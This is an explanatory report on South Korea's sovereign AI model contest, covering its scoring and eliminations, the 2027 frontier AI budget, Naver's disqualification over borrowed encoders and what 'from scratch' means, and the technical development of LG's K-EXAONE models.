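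The published figures don't include Motif's total, but its range can be calculated from them. The averages in the table add up to 68.84, so the four teams together had about 275.4 points. According to 이's November article on K-EXAONE 2.5, SK Telecom scored 70.6, Upstage scored 69.9, and LG came third. That leaves about 134.9 points for LG and Motif together. LG finished behind Upstage and ahead of Motif, so Motif must have had between 65 and 67.5 points, at most five fewer than LG.

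Motif scored at least 23.9 points on the two benchmarks, so it can have received no more than about 43.6 from the experts and users, below the average of 46.3. That fits Ryu's explanation that Motif was technically excellent but scored somewhat lower for usability and practical application. Upstage came second overall without ranking first on any of the five items. The experts liked that it had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with FuriosaAI on Korean chips.

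Money Today concluded that the user scores decided which teams advanced. Ryu would not name a decisive item and said that the public panel had not affected the result. He also dismissed an industry suspicion that one team had tuned its model to the index. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

The index's effect on the result depended partly on the scoring scale. If the ministry had given the full 25 points for matching the best model in the world, which would also have been closer to the 95 percent target, Motif's lead over LG on that item would have been 6.3 points instead of 4. That could have reversed the order of the two teams if the final margin was small. Motif objected to the result, and the ministry dismissed the objection in September.

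### A second programme from October 2026

By then the ministry was already planning something larger. After the Mythos announcement in April, it had spent two months asking companies and experts whether Korea could still catch up through the contest. Ryu said they agreed that a few more GPUs would not be enough and that the country had to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*).

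On 2 October Ryu presented a plan with two tracks, but explained the connection between them so unclearly that the ministry had to issue a clarification that night. The contest is continuing, and its third round, which began in September, lasts until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to choose the two winners in mid-February, and they will then get the originally planned fourth period of support.

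The frontier programme is separate and much bigger. The government put the 4.7 trillion won for it into its 2027 budget proposal. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, itemised the plan:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data
- 25 billion won for researchers

The data budget comes to 0.8 won per token. That is far too much to pay for ordinary web text, so the ministry presumably wants material that experts write or check. A trillion tokens is less than a tenth of what LG used to pre-train K-EXAONE.

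Companies that never took part in the contest may apply for the state's investment. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, so the investment programme aims only to roughly match China's top models. Bae wants something close to that from the contest's third round, which helps explain why many people have confused the programmes.

Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two winners, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reported. But the contest gives a company about 1,000 GPUs, while the frontier programme would give it 10,000 or more. Bae feared accusations of favouritism, so the ministry switched to an open call and an equity stake. Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party warned that the company could still become a monopoly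 for a favoured few because of its size. Park put its planned capital at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors.

The value of winning the contest is still unclear. Ryu said in October that the finalists deserved some consideration but that this must not distort how the money was spent. In November 이 reported that the ministry would offer them a place in the frontier programme first.

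### What the National Assembly approved

The People Power Party entered the budget negotiations promising deep cuts to the 4.7 trillion won, which it counted among projects that favour particular groups (송, *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능…104조 미래대응기금 전액 국채 상환해야"*, 2026). It also objected to the government's decision to move the frontier programme from the general budget to a new Future Fund, which invests excess tax revenue from the chip boom. Park argued that parliament would have no control over the programme there (Segye Ilbo, *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화”*, 2026).

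The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The two main parties agreed to set up the fund and to let the government change its spending by up to 20 percent without parliament's approval, rather than the 30 percent the government had wanted, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026).

The final budget seems to have kept almost all of the proposed funding for frontier AI. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent so that work on a top-level model can begin, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion, so the ministry may have rounded the same sum up in one document and down in the other. The ministry released only about two pages on its final budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI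 대전환' 확대*. Those pages do not show whether the 3.85 trillion won for GPUs is unchanged.

The ministry had said it would invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose where to invest as early as February, the month it picks the contest's winners. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the ministry to publish its GPU distribution rules early and to reserve some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories.

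### The dispute over elimination rounds

Korea JoongAng Daily reported that many people in the industry call the elimination contest a failure, mainly because it is slow and spreads resources thinly. The ministry has largely accepted this criticism for frontier models. Three teams share about 3,000 GPUs in the current round, and two of them will be chosen. Naver, NC AI and Motif are already out of the contest.

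Others object that the rules changed during the contest. Companies joined a contest with a published target and schedule, and a year later the ministry started a programme with perhaps ten times the GPUs and different entry conditions. Ryu answered that the application guidelines had allowed the government to adjust or suspend support, and that nobody could have predicted a year like 2026. The guidelines may settle the legal question, but companies also need to know what they can win before they commit their best engineers for two years.

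*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects more specific proposals for the scoring. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an outside index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score, because a higher share would steer public money towards a foreign leaderboard. The August weight of 25 percent was already within that range. Lee also wants usability judged by reproducible measures, such as response time, the cost of running the model and compatibility with other software. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants the usability targets disclosed in advance, so that the losers can accept the result. This would have helped in August, when the ministry cited usability as Motif's weakness but would not disclose the startup's score.

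The contest has also drawn accusations of bias. In November an opposition lawmaker, Cho Bae-sook, questioned Upstage's selection because Ha Jung-woo, now on the president's AI council, had advised the company and owned 10,000 of its shares while working at Naver. Ryu replied that experts had chosen the teams fairly and without influence from Ha, according to Pressian's *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기…정부 "영향력 없었다"*.

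The ministry defends the contest by saying that Korea now ranks third in the world. This is correct if countries are ranked by their best model on the Artificial Analysis index. But Korea's best model was Motif 3, from a team that the ministry did not select in 2025, later let in as a replacement and then eliminated.

LG's record supports the ministry's case better. LG came last on benchmarks in August, then released K-EXAONE 2.5 within three months, with large gains on the kind of test where it had been weak. 이 thinks the August result explains why LG put benchmark scores at the centre of that release. The threat of elimination may well have sped up LG's work, but it may also have led the company to focus on raising its test scores.

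Motif now has to manage without the contest's GPUs. Ryu said Motif could apply to other government programmes but that special help for one company would be inappropriate. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University thinks what happens to the eliminated teams over the following six months will test the ministry's claim to be building an industry.

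## Training from scratch and the Naver case

Naver Cloud, Naver's cloud and AI subsidiary, ranked among the top four of the five teams in the first round of the Korean model contest, high enough to advance, according to AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026). But the science ministry disqualified it because it had not trained its whole model from scratch. Naver had been training large models on Korean text since 2021, and the dispute concerned much smaller components that let its newest models take in images and sound.

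### Naver's models and the data behind them

Less than 0.02 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 was Korean, counted by characters. Naver built HyperCLOVA in 2021 to fill that gap. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 82 billion parameters, smaller than the one Naver had announced in May. Naver used GPT-3's design but collected its own 562 billion tokens of training text, 97 percent of them Korean.

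Naver's portal supplied most of HyperCLOVA's training tokens. Blogs made up 49 percent, online communities called cafes 15 percent, news 13 percent, and Naver's question-and-answer site, KiN, 5 percent. Because Naver runs KiN, it could filter answers using information that an outsider copying the pages may not have. The team kept only answers that the questioner had accepted or that certified experts such as doctors had written, and it dropped accepted answers from users with low reputation scores. Naver's services also provided uses for the model, such as writing advertising headlines. In a staff trial, a product designer judged 99 percent of its headlines good enough to use.

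The model wrote English poorly. Translating from Korean into English, it scored 10 on a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, while an ordinary translation system scored 40. The team suspected that the model's training data contained too little English.

Naver changed the mix of training data for HyperCLOVA X, which it released in two sizes without disclosing their parameter counts. About a third of the data was Korean, and the rest was program code and text in other languages, mostly English. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) lists an average score of 72 for the larger model on Korean benchmarks, against 49 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Both averaged 58 on English benchmarks, but Naver's model scored 24 to Llama's 37 on questions that people had typed into an English-language search engine.

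Naver also trained its tokenizer to separate word stems from the particles and endings that Korean attaches to them. In Naver's test, the average Korean document took 676 tokens, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4's tokenizer, which has the same vocabulary size. English documents took almost the same number with both. Korean customers therefore need about half as many tokens for the same text, and the model can take in longer documents.

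HyperCLOVA X THINK followed in June 2025 as Naver's first model trained to reason step by step before answering. Naver pre-trained it on about 6 trillion tokens. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver's quality filters kept 20 percent of blog documents, 2.4 percent of cafe documents and 0.27 percent of general web pages in a sample. Naver set some thresholds separately for each source, so these rates are not an exact comparison of quality. Still, the rate for blogs was about 70 times the rate for the open web, which suggests that a portal with a large blogging service has an advantage in collecting good Korean training text. On KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, the model scored 69.7, compared with 63.5 for Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

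Naver entered two models in the contest in December 2025. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think has 32 billion parameters and takes text and images as input. SEED 8B Omni has 8 billion parameters and can take in and produce text, images and sound. For the larger model, Naver replaced the Korean rules in an open-source OpenAI tokenizer with its own. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that the model scored 87 on a test of Korean culture and language, compared with 64 for LG's EXAONE 4.0, but 71 on KMMLU, compared with 75 for EXAONE. It reached the top 4 percent on the mathematics section of the 2026 university entrance exam, though Naver let it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer.

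### Selling sovereignty abroad

Naver markets this experience to other countries. Its 2024 technical report offers HyperCLOVA X as a guide for countries that want "sovereign LLMs". *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'* (Jie, 2024) reports that Naver's top executives visited Nvidia in California that summer, and that a Naver official said the two companies would develop models that respect each region's cultural values. Naver has made a similar pitch to Europeans on Futurium, a European Commission website, where *HyperCLOVA X* defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and a model that a country or company can fully own and control.

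A government that bought a model from Naver would have a Korean supplier instead of an American one. It would become more independent only if it also received the weights and trained its own people to build the next version. In Korea, Naver Cloud sells foreign models too. Mistral's *NAVER Cloud* describes an arrangement that gives Korean manufacturers the French company's models on Naver's cloud, so their data can stay in the country.

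### What counts as from scratch

A model is trained from scratch if all its weights started as random numbers and got their final values from its own developer's training. This definition covers only the weights, and developers often borrow other things from one another. The argument in January 2026 was confusing partly because people used one phrase for several kinds of borrowing.

| What the developer borrows | Still from scratch? | Example |
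|---|---|---|
| Architecture, the design of the layers | Yes | HyperCLOVA used GPT-3's |
| Code for training or running a model | Yes | HyperCLOVA used Nvidia's Megatron-LM |
| Weights, kept frozen | No | The audio encoder in SEED 8B Omni |
| Weights, then trained further | No | The vision encoder in SEED 32B Think |
| Another model's answers, used as training data | Yes, but see below | Synthetic text in most recent models |

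A model with random weights can do nothing useful, so a developer who copies an architecture still has to pay for all the training. Borrowed code saves engineering time but contains no knowledge of language. The developer should credit the source and follow its licence.

Borrowed weights contain the results of someone else's training. A developer can freeze them, so that later training leaves them unchanged, or keep adjusting them, though adjustment often changes them very little. For example, another company made INTELLECT-3 by further training the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compared one small group of weights in the two models and found that this extra training had changed only about 0.1 percent of the values in the deepest layers.

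### How to tell whether weights are borrowed

Upstage, the startup in the contest, faced the first accusation of the winter. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, claimed that the weights of Upstage's Solar Open 100B were 96.8 percent similar to those of GLM-4.5-Air. He suggested that Upstage might have trained the Chinese model further instead of building its own.

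Ko had compared the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals between layers, by cosine similarity. This treats each model's weights as a long arrow and measures whether the arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and often close in value, so any two sets point in roughly the same direction and their cosine similarity is high. For example, a = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and b = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 2.98 / 3.02, or about 0.99, although their values run in opposite order. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each set's average before comparing. The two sets become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which have a correlation of −1.

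Sionic AI published a second analysis that did this and withdrew the technical conclusion of the first. The correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had a correlation of 0.02 with each of them. GLM and INTELLECT-3, which are related, had a correlation of about 1.0.

This removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove its innocence, because Ko's second analysis covered less than 0.0002 percent of Solar's weights. Upstage's own records were better evidence. On 2 January its chief executive, Sung Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported. The logs help because a model with random weights initially gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 its error at the first step should be about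 ln(100,000), or 11.5. A model that starts from another model's trained weights normally has a much lower initial error. Ko's side apologised, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

The ministry later checked all the other teams' technical reports and found that they had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited the work they drew on. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the experts considered this an ethical shortcoming that should not decide whether a team passed.

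### The evidence against Naver

The accusation against Naver came days later and was much stronger. It concerned the vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process. Someone had compared the encoder in Naver's 32-billion-parameter model with the one in Alibaba's Qwen and found a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent. The Pearson correlation was at least 98.98 percent, according to Newsspace (2026), so the flaw in Ko's first test could not explain the match. Independently trained encoders would have given values close to zero.

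Naver did not dispute where the encoder came from. It told The Asia Business Daily that it had chosen a standard, high-performing part to make the whole model more stable, and that it had its own vision technology. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, and said it could switch to its own encoder later. Critics replied that the encoder also determines which visual information is important, which is partly the brain's job.

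The two sides also disagreed about how much of the model Naver had borrowed. Industry sources put the encoder at 12 percent of the parameters, or 3.8 billion. That looks too high, because the encoder Naver has since built to do the same job has 637 million parameters, which would be only 2 percent of a 32-billion-parameter model. Naver told the ministry that the share was low, but only after the evaluation had closed.

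### The ministry's ruling

On 15 January Ryu said the criterion was that a team must initialise the weights and then form them through its own training. He said Naver had admitted in its technical report that it used an open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. In The Korea Times he added that a team starting from an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with data it had secured independently.

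When asked whether external encoders were always forbidden, however, Ryu answered that they were common and that the problem was that Naver's were frozen. This sounds like a looser rule, under which further training would have been enough. Naver's published reports suggest that part of its entry would have passed under that rule. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, Naver describes keeping the vision encoder "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks, objects and writing. The similarity figures support this, because a frozen copy would match Qwen's encoder exactly. But Naver kept the audio encoder frozen in the smaller contest model, along with an image tokenizer trained by other researchers, according to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026).

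The ministry can't have wanted the looser rule, because it would let a team download all of Qwen, train it lightly and enter it as Korean, which the contest's guidelines excluded. Under the strict rule, Naver fails on both encoders, whether or not they were frozen. So the ruling was right, although part of Ryu's explanation was probably wrong.

Naver had better grounds to complain that the rules were unclear beforehand. The call for proposals required a model "domestically developed from design to pre-training" and free of third-party licensing problems, but did not make clear whether this applied to every component. A week before the ruling, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. When the ministry picked Naver in August 2025, Naver was already planning to integrate technology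 from its American partner Twelve Labs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. However, Ryu said Naver never asked about encoders in advance. Choi Byungho of Korea University thought Naver had the necessary technology but made a strategic mistake by entering a model that did not fit the requirements.

The ministry promised to make the standard more specific by scoring teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. Graded scores suit models built from several parts better than a pass-or-fail rule does. A team with a foreign encoder and its own language model has done most of the work, but a pass-or-fail rule treats it the same as a team that has done almost none.

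### A borrowed encoder, later replaced

A company could train a language model from random weights, attach a foreign encoder, train the two together, and a year later replace the encoder with its own. The final model would contain no foreign weights, so it would meet the definition. But the language model's weights would have been adjusted to the foreign encoder's output for a year, and some of its ability to interpret images would have come through that encoder. It would be cleaner to return to the language model from before the joint training and repeat that training with the new encoder.

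NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026) introduced HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder that Naver trained from random weights on Korean and English image-caption pairs. Naver then connected the encoder to a small language model, trained the two together so that the encoder would learn to pick out small text and other detail, and discarded the language model. It used the finished encoder in SEED 4B, a new model with 4 billion parameters, together with an audio encoder it had trained on about 1,000 hours of speech.

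SEED 4B beat the older 8B Omni on every benchmark in Naver's comparison, which shows that Naver could replace the foreign parts without a visible loss. Its January claim that it could do so was therefore credible, though Naver took five months to demonstrate it and used a model an eighth the size of its main contest entry. The comparison doesn't show that the new encoders are better than the borrowed ones, because Naver also gave SEED 4B much more training in reasoning, and the largest gain by far, 52 points, was in mathematics. The replacement makes SEED 4B a stronger candidate for the label "from scratch" but doesn't strengthen the case for the models Naver entered in December.

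### A model trained on a foreign model's answers

Suppose a Korean company starts with random weights and trains only on 10 trillion tokens of text written by an American chatbot. The model is from scratch by the definition, because the company's own training produced every weight. It would also pass the tests used in January, since its weights would show no correlation with the chatbot's and its training log would start at the expected level of error.

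Yet nearly all of the model's information about Korea would come from the American model, with the same mistakes and gaps. The company would have learned how to run a large training job but not how to collect and clean data. It might also have broken the American developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on its chatbot's answers. To build the next version, the company would need access to the next chatbot.

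Ryu's demand for independently secured data would exclude this model, so the ministry's criterion covers more than the starting point of the weights. Using "from scratch" only for the weights and treating the data separately is clearer, because models can rely on borrowed data to different degrees. Naver used its own earlier models to write extra Korean text for THINK on subjects such as law and history, where good material is scarce. For SEED 32B Think, it adapted a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to score the quality of Korean documents and help decide which ones to discard. Alibaba's model therefore slightly influenced the training data, though SEED 32B Think contains none of its weights. The extent of such influence can be determined only from the developer's data records.

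### Naver after the contest

Naver has kept building models since it left the contest, and the state still supports one of them. In September 2026 a consortium led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom to win a government project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The consortium's 32 members include LG CNS and the operator of Korea's nuclear power plants. It plans to train two models, one based on HyperCLOVA X for defending systems and one based on LG's EXAONE for attacking them, so that each covers what the other lacks.

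The government is offering up to 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs for ten months. Naver plans to add 4,000 of its own, about four times what each remaining contest team currently gets from the state. NAVER (2026) also announced in July, with Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield, that it would enlarge a planned AI installation at its data centre in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts, for use by Korean and American developers.

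## LG's EXAONE models and what scaling up involves

LG AI Research won the round of the contest that eliminated Naver, with a model whose weights it had trained itself. By the end of July 2026 it had enlarged that model into a successor more than three times as large and released it.

### What the LG group uses EXAONE for

Koo Kwang-mo, chairman of the LG group, led the creation of LG AI Research in 2020, according to 김 (2026), in *K-AI 1차 평가 통과…임우형 LG연구원장 "생태계 구축 선도할 것"*. LG's own battery, chemical, display and appliance companies were the first to use its work. 서 (2026), in *LG, AI로 불량 잡고 신소재 찾는다…'자율공장'까지*, reported that the laboratory had by its own count solved more than 100 industrial problems since then, including predicting how long a battery will last, spotting defective products and planning production.

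EXAONE is now the name of a collection of models, several of which do very different work from a chatbot. EXAONE Tabular makes predictions from tables of factory data, such as process conditions and equipment status. EXAONE Omni-Inspect looks for visible defects and needs no retraining when the product changes. EXAONE Discovery designs materials. LG's cosmetics company used the laboratory's AI to screen 420,000 candidate substances in a day and found one that it says acts against hair loss. EXAONE BI makes financial forecasts, which LG sells with the London Stock Exchange Group.

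Lee Hwa-young, who runs the laboratory's AI business, said in September that each project with an LG company saves tens of billions of won (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력"*). Lee now wants to sell the industrial models to other companies, including Samsung if it is interested, but gave no sales target. Korean customers would mostly run them on their own machines.

Lee's examples were running chemical plants, inspecting parts, and forecasting demand and raw material prices. Specialised prediction models handle most of these tasks, so the savings are weak evidence that LG needs a very large language model.

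### The smaller models before K-EXAONE

The EXAONE models that LG released for download before the contest were small. One in the EXAONE 3.5 series had 2.4 billion parameters. EXAONE Deep added step-by-step reasoning, and *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes a model that can either reason at length or answer directly. LG made a version with 32 billion parameters and one with 1.2 billion for use on devices.

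In the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, LG attributes the small size of its earlier models to Korea's shortage of AI chips and data centres. Government-supplied GPUs eased that shortage, and LG had K-EXAONE ready five months after starting work on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *[신년 인터뷰] 임우형 LG AI 연구원장 "AI, 이제 실행의 시대…신뢰가 성패 가른다"*.

LG has continued to develop its smaller models. EXAONE 4.5, released in April 2026, adds a vision encoder to EXAONE 4.0. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how LG trained the model with an emphasis on documents. The model is cheap to run. The interior ministry chose it to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and the food and drug ministry uses it in reviewing new medicines.

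### Hybrid attention and long documents

K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters in 48 layers. All layers except the first use a mixture of experts. LG kept the first layer dense to make training more stable.

Each layer also has an attention step, in which a token collects information from the tokens before it. This takes a lot of memory with long texts, because the model has to keep a record of every earlier token in every layer. K-EXAONE stores 2,048 numbers per token per layer. If all 48 layers attended to the whole text, a document of the maximum length, about 262,000 tokens, would require storing 26 billion numbers.

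LG's solution is hybrid attention, in which three out of every four layers attend only to the last 128 tokens and the fourth attends to all the preceding tokens. The 12 full layers need 6.4 billion numbers and the other 36 together need about 9 million, so the total falls by three quarters. Information from the start of a long document still reaches the end, but only through the 12 full layers.

LG AI Research's *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026) reports that K-EXAONE uses 70 percent less memory and computation than EXAONE 4.0. But EXAONE 4.0 already had hybrid attention, with a window of 4,096 tokens. In a model of K-EXAONE's shape, shrinking that window to 128 tokens reduces attention memory by about 70 percent on a 4,000-token text, but by only about 4 percent on a document of the maximum length. The large saving on long documents comes from the hybrid design, which LG had already introduced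 in EXAONE 4.0.

For K-EXAONE's tokenizer, LG kept the most frequently used 70 percent of the old vocabulary and gave the remaining space to new languages, science and code. Each token now covers 29 percent more Korean text and 20 percent more English text than before, so documents take fewer tokens. K-EXAONE also has a small module that predicts one token ahead for the main model to check, which makes text generation about 1.5 times as fast.

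### How LG trained K-EXAONE

LG pre-trained the model on 11 trillion tokens in three stages, which built general knowledge, then specialist knowledge, then reasoning. To make the reasoning material, LG had a model write out a train of thought about each document, then joined the document and the train of thought into a single training text. Because good material was scarce in some of the six languages, LG also generated text that carried specialist knowledge from one language into others.

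LG pre-trained the model on sequences of at most about 8,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 32,000 and finally to 256,000. A model that trains only on long documents can get worse at short ones, so LG mixed some of the original data back in. It tested the model by hiding a fact in a long text and asking for it, and repeated the training until the model found the fact nearly every time.

LG made some of the examples for the first step of post-training from data that a Korean public agency supplied. To teach the model to use software tools, LG had language models invent simulated tools and tasks with checkable results. It then discarded the unrealistic and unsolvable tasks, leaving several hundred.

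Reinforcement learning came next. The model answers the same question several times, a checker gives each answer a reward r, and the training compares each answer with the others:

advantage of answer i = r_i − average reward of the other answers

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so the right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer has 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so LG dropped such questions to save computing time. LG also froze the router, so this step changed the experts without changing how the model chooses among them.

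Preference learning compared responses in a similar way, with the scores rescaled so that the best response got +1 and the worst −1.

K-EXAONE improved most on the tasks that this later training targeted. It scored 73.5 on simulated customer service for a telecoms company, up from 23.7 for EXAONE 4.0, and 67.3 on following detailed instructions, up from 36.0. It scored 67.3 on Korean professional exams, slightly below EXAONE 4.0's 67.7. LG changed the model's size, data and post-training together, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

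### Upcycling to 750 billion parameters

LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by adding layers and experts to the finished K-EXAONE and continuing to train it, a method called upcycling. In *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) contrast this with training from scratch, by which they mean starting from random weights. K-EXAONE 2.0 still meets the contest's requirement because all the weights it inherited came from LG's own training.

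Upcycling usually means converting a dense model into a mixture of experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how to do this in Nvidia's training software. The developer copies pieces of a trained layer into several experts and duplicates part of the router's weights, so the enlarged model at first produces exactly the same output as the old one. The extra parameters add nothing until further training makes the copies differ from one another.

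LG started from a model that was already a mixture of experts and enlarged it in two directions. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] LG, 더 크게 진화한 'K-엑사원'…확산 속도전*, reports that it went from 48 layers to 78 and from 128 experts per layer to 256. The two changes had different costs:

- Each token still passes through only nine experts per layer, so doubling the experts takes more memory but hardly any more arithmetic.
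- Each token passes through every layer, so the extra layers do add arithmetic. Layers grew by a factor of 1.6, and so did the active parameters, from 23 billion to 37 billion.

Nearly all of the model's 750 billion parameters are in its experts. Based on the dimensions on LG's model card, each expert has about 37.7 million parameters. There are 257 experts in each of 76 layers, including one that handles every token, for a total of about 737 billion parameters.

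### How much computing upcycling saves

이 gives LG's reason for upcycling: a fresh start would throw away the computation, data and know-how that went into the first model. The formula for training compute shows roughly how much was at stake. Putting the larger model through 11 trillion tokens from random weights would have taken

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each team had 768 state-funded chips at the time. At 5 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, training from scratch would have taken about ten and a half weeks without interruption just to match the training K-EXAONE had already had. With upcycling, each further trillion tokens took about one week. The time saved was a good reason to upcycle for a company with half a year between evaluations, though it would matter less to one with 10,000 chips.

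Upstage, which was in the same round, instead changed its architecture so much that only about 2.3 percent of the new model's parameters could come from the old one, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and it trained on 10 trillion tokens. This was feasible because its model has only 15 billion active parameters. By the same formula, the training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, little more than a third of what LG would have needed.

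### The numbers that grew too large

Enlarging the model made the activations in its deeper layers extremely large. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and extremely large ones can ruin a training run or make a finished model produce nonsense.

The source was a component called SwiGLU, which nearly all recent models use inside their experts. It sends its input through two parallel branches and multiplies the results:

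SwiGLU(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) · W_up x)

Here the W's are tables of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If both branches grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes this growth for certain common pairs of tokens, even though training kept the weights small. It adds that Muon, a method for adjusting the weights, makes such components more prone to the problem. LG had also used Muon to train the first K-EXAONE.

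LG AI Research fixed the problem by clamping the two branches, replacing any value above a set limit with the limit itself. The Step 3.5 Flash developers found that clipping activations did almost no harm, since normal values rarely reach the limit. LG reports that clamping made both training and use of the model more stable. After enlarging the model, LG continued pre-training, then concentrated on difficult material in a middle stage, and finished with post-training.

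### What the bigger model gained

LG announced an average of 70.1 on 24 benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the first K-EXAONE. A plain average of the 24 scores on the model card is about three points higher for both models, so LG must have combined them differently, but the gain is similar. It was very uneven, as a selection shows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
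| OpenAI-MRCR | Finding earlier passages in very long conversations | 52.3 | 94.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.4 | 68.2 |
| PolyMath | Mathematics in many languages | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through a computer's command line | 30.3 | 43.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional exams | 67.3 | 69.1 |
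| τ3-Banking | Customer service for a bank, using tools | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | University-level knowledge | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | 80.7 | 78.4 |

The first four and a safety test account for about three quarters of the total improvement. On the other 19 benchmarks, the bigger model gained less than two points on average and did slightly worse on four of them. The added parameters brought little extra knowledge of the kind exams measure. The bigger model also still trailed the leading Chinese open models on most of the benchmarks.

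K-EXAONE 2.0 costs much more to run than the first K-EXAONE. LG had advertised the first model as able to run on Nvidia A100-class chips, which were then two generations old, but its instructions for 2.0 use sixteen H200s.

Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, defended the decision to scale up after the August evaluation, in which LG came last on benchmarks. 박 (2026) quotes him in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"* as saying that small models alone could not close the gap with the global companies, so scaling up was unavoidable. Lim conceded that the improvement might look modest and called the round a technical test on the way to a frontier model.

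### Eight more weeks

The best evidence for Lim's view is K-EXAONE 2.5, which LG opened to developers on 9 November after eight more weeks of training. *'기술 초격화' 선택과 집중 강조 구광모…LG, 독자 AI 경쟁력 강화* (김, 2026) credits the gains to better data, post-training and reinforcement learning. LG made the API free partly so outsiders could verify the results.

LG says that overall performance on 24 benchmarks rose by more than 70 percent. This can't be a rise in the average of the 24 scores from July, because that average was 70.1, and a 70 percent increase would bring it to 119 on tests with a maximum of 100. Either LG used other tests, or it averaged the percentage gains, in which case the tests with the lowest starting scores dominate the average.

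K-EXAONE 2.5's published score on Claw-Eval, a test of solving workplace problems, was no higher than 2.0's. The Korea Times reported 77.3 for 2.5, and LG's model card listed 77.7 for 2.0 in July, though LG may have changed the test's settings in between. On the office and coding tasks that LG chose to report, 2.5 roughly matched two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3.

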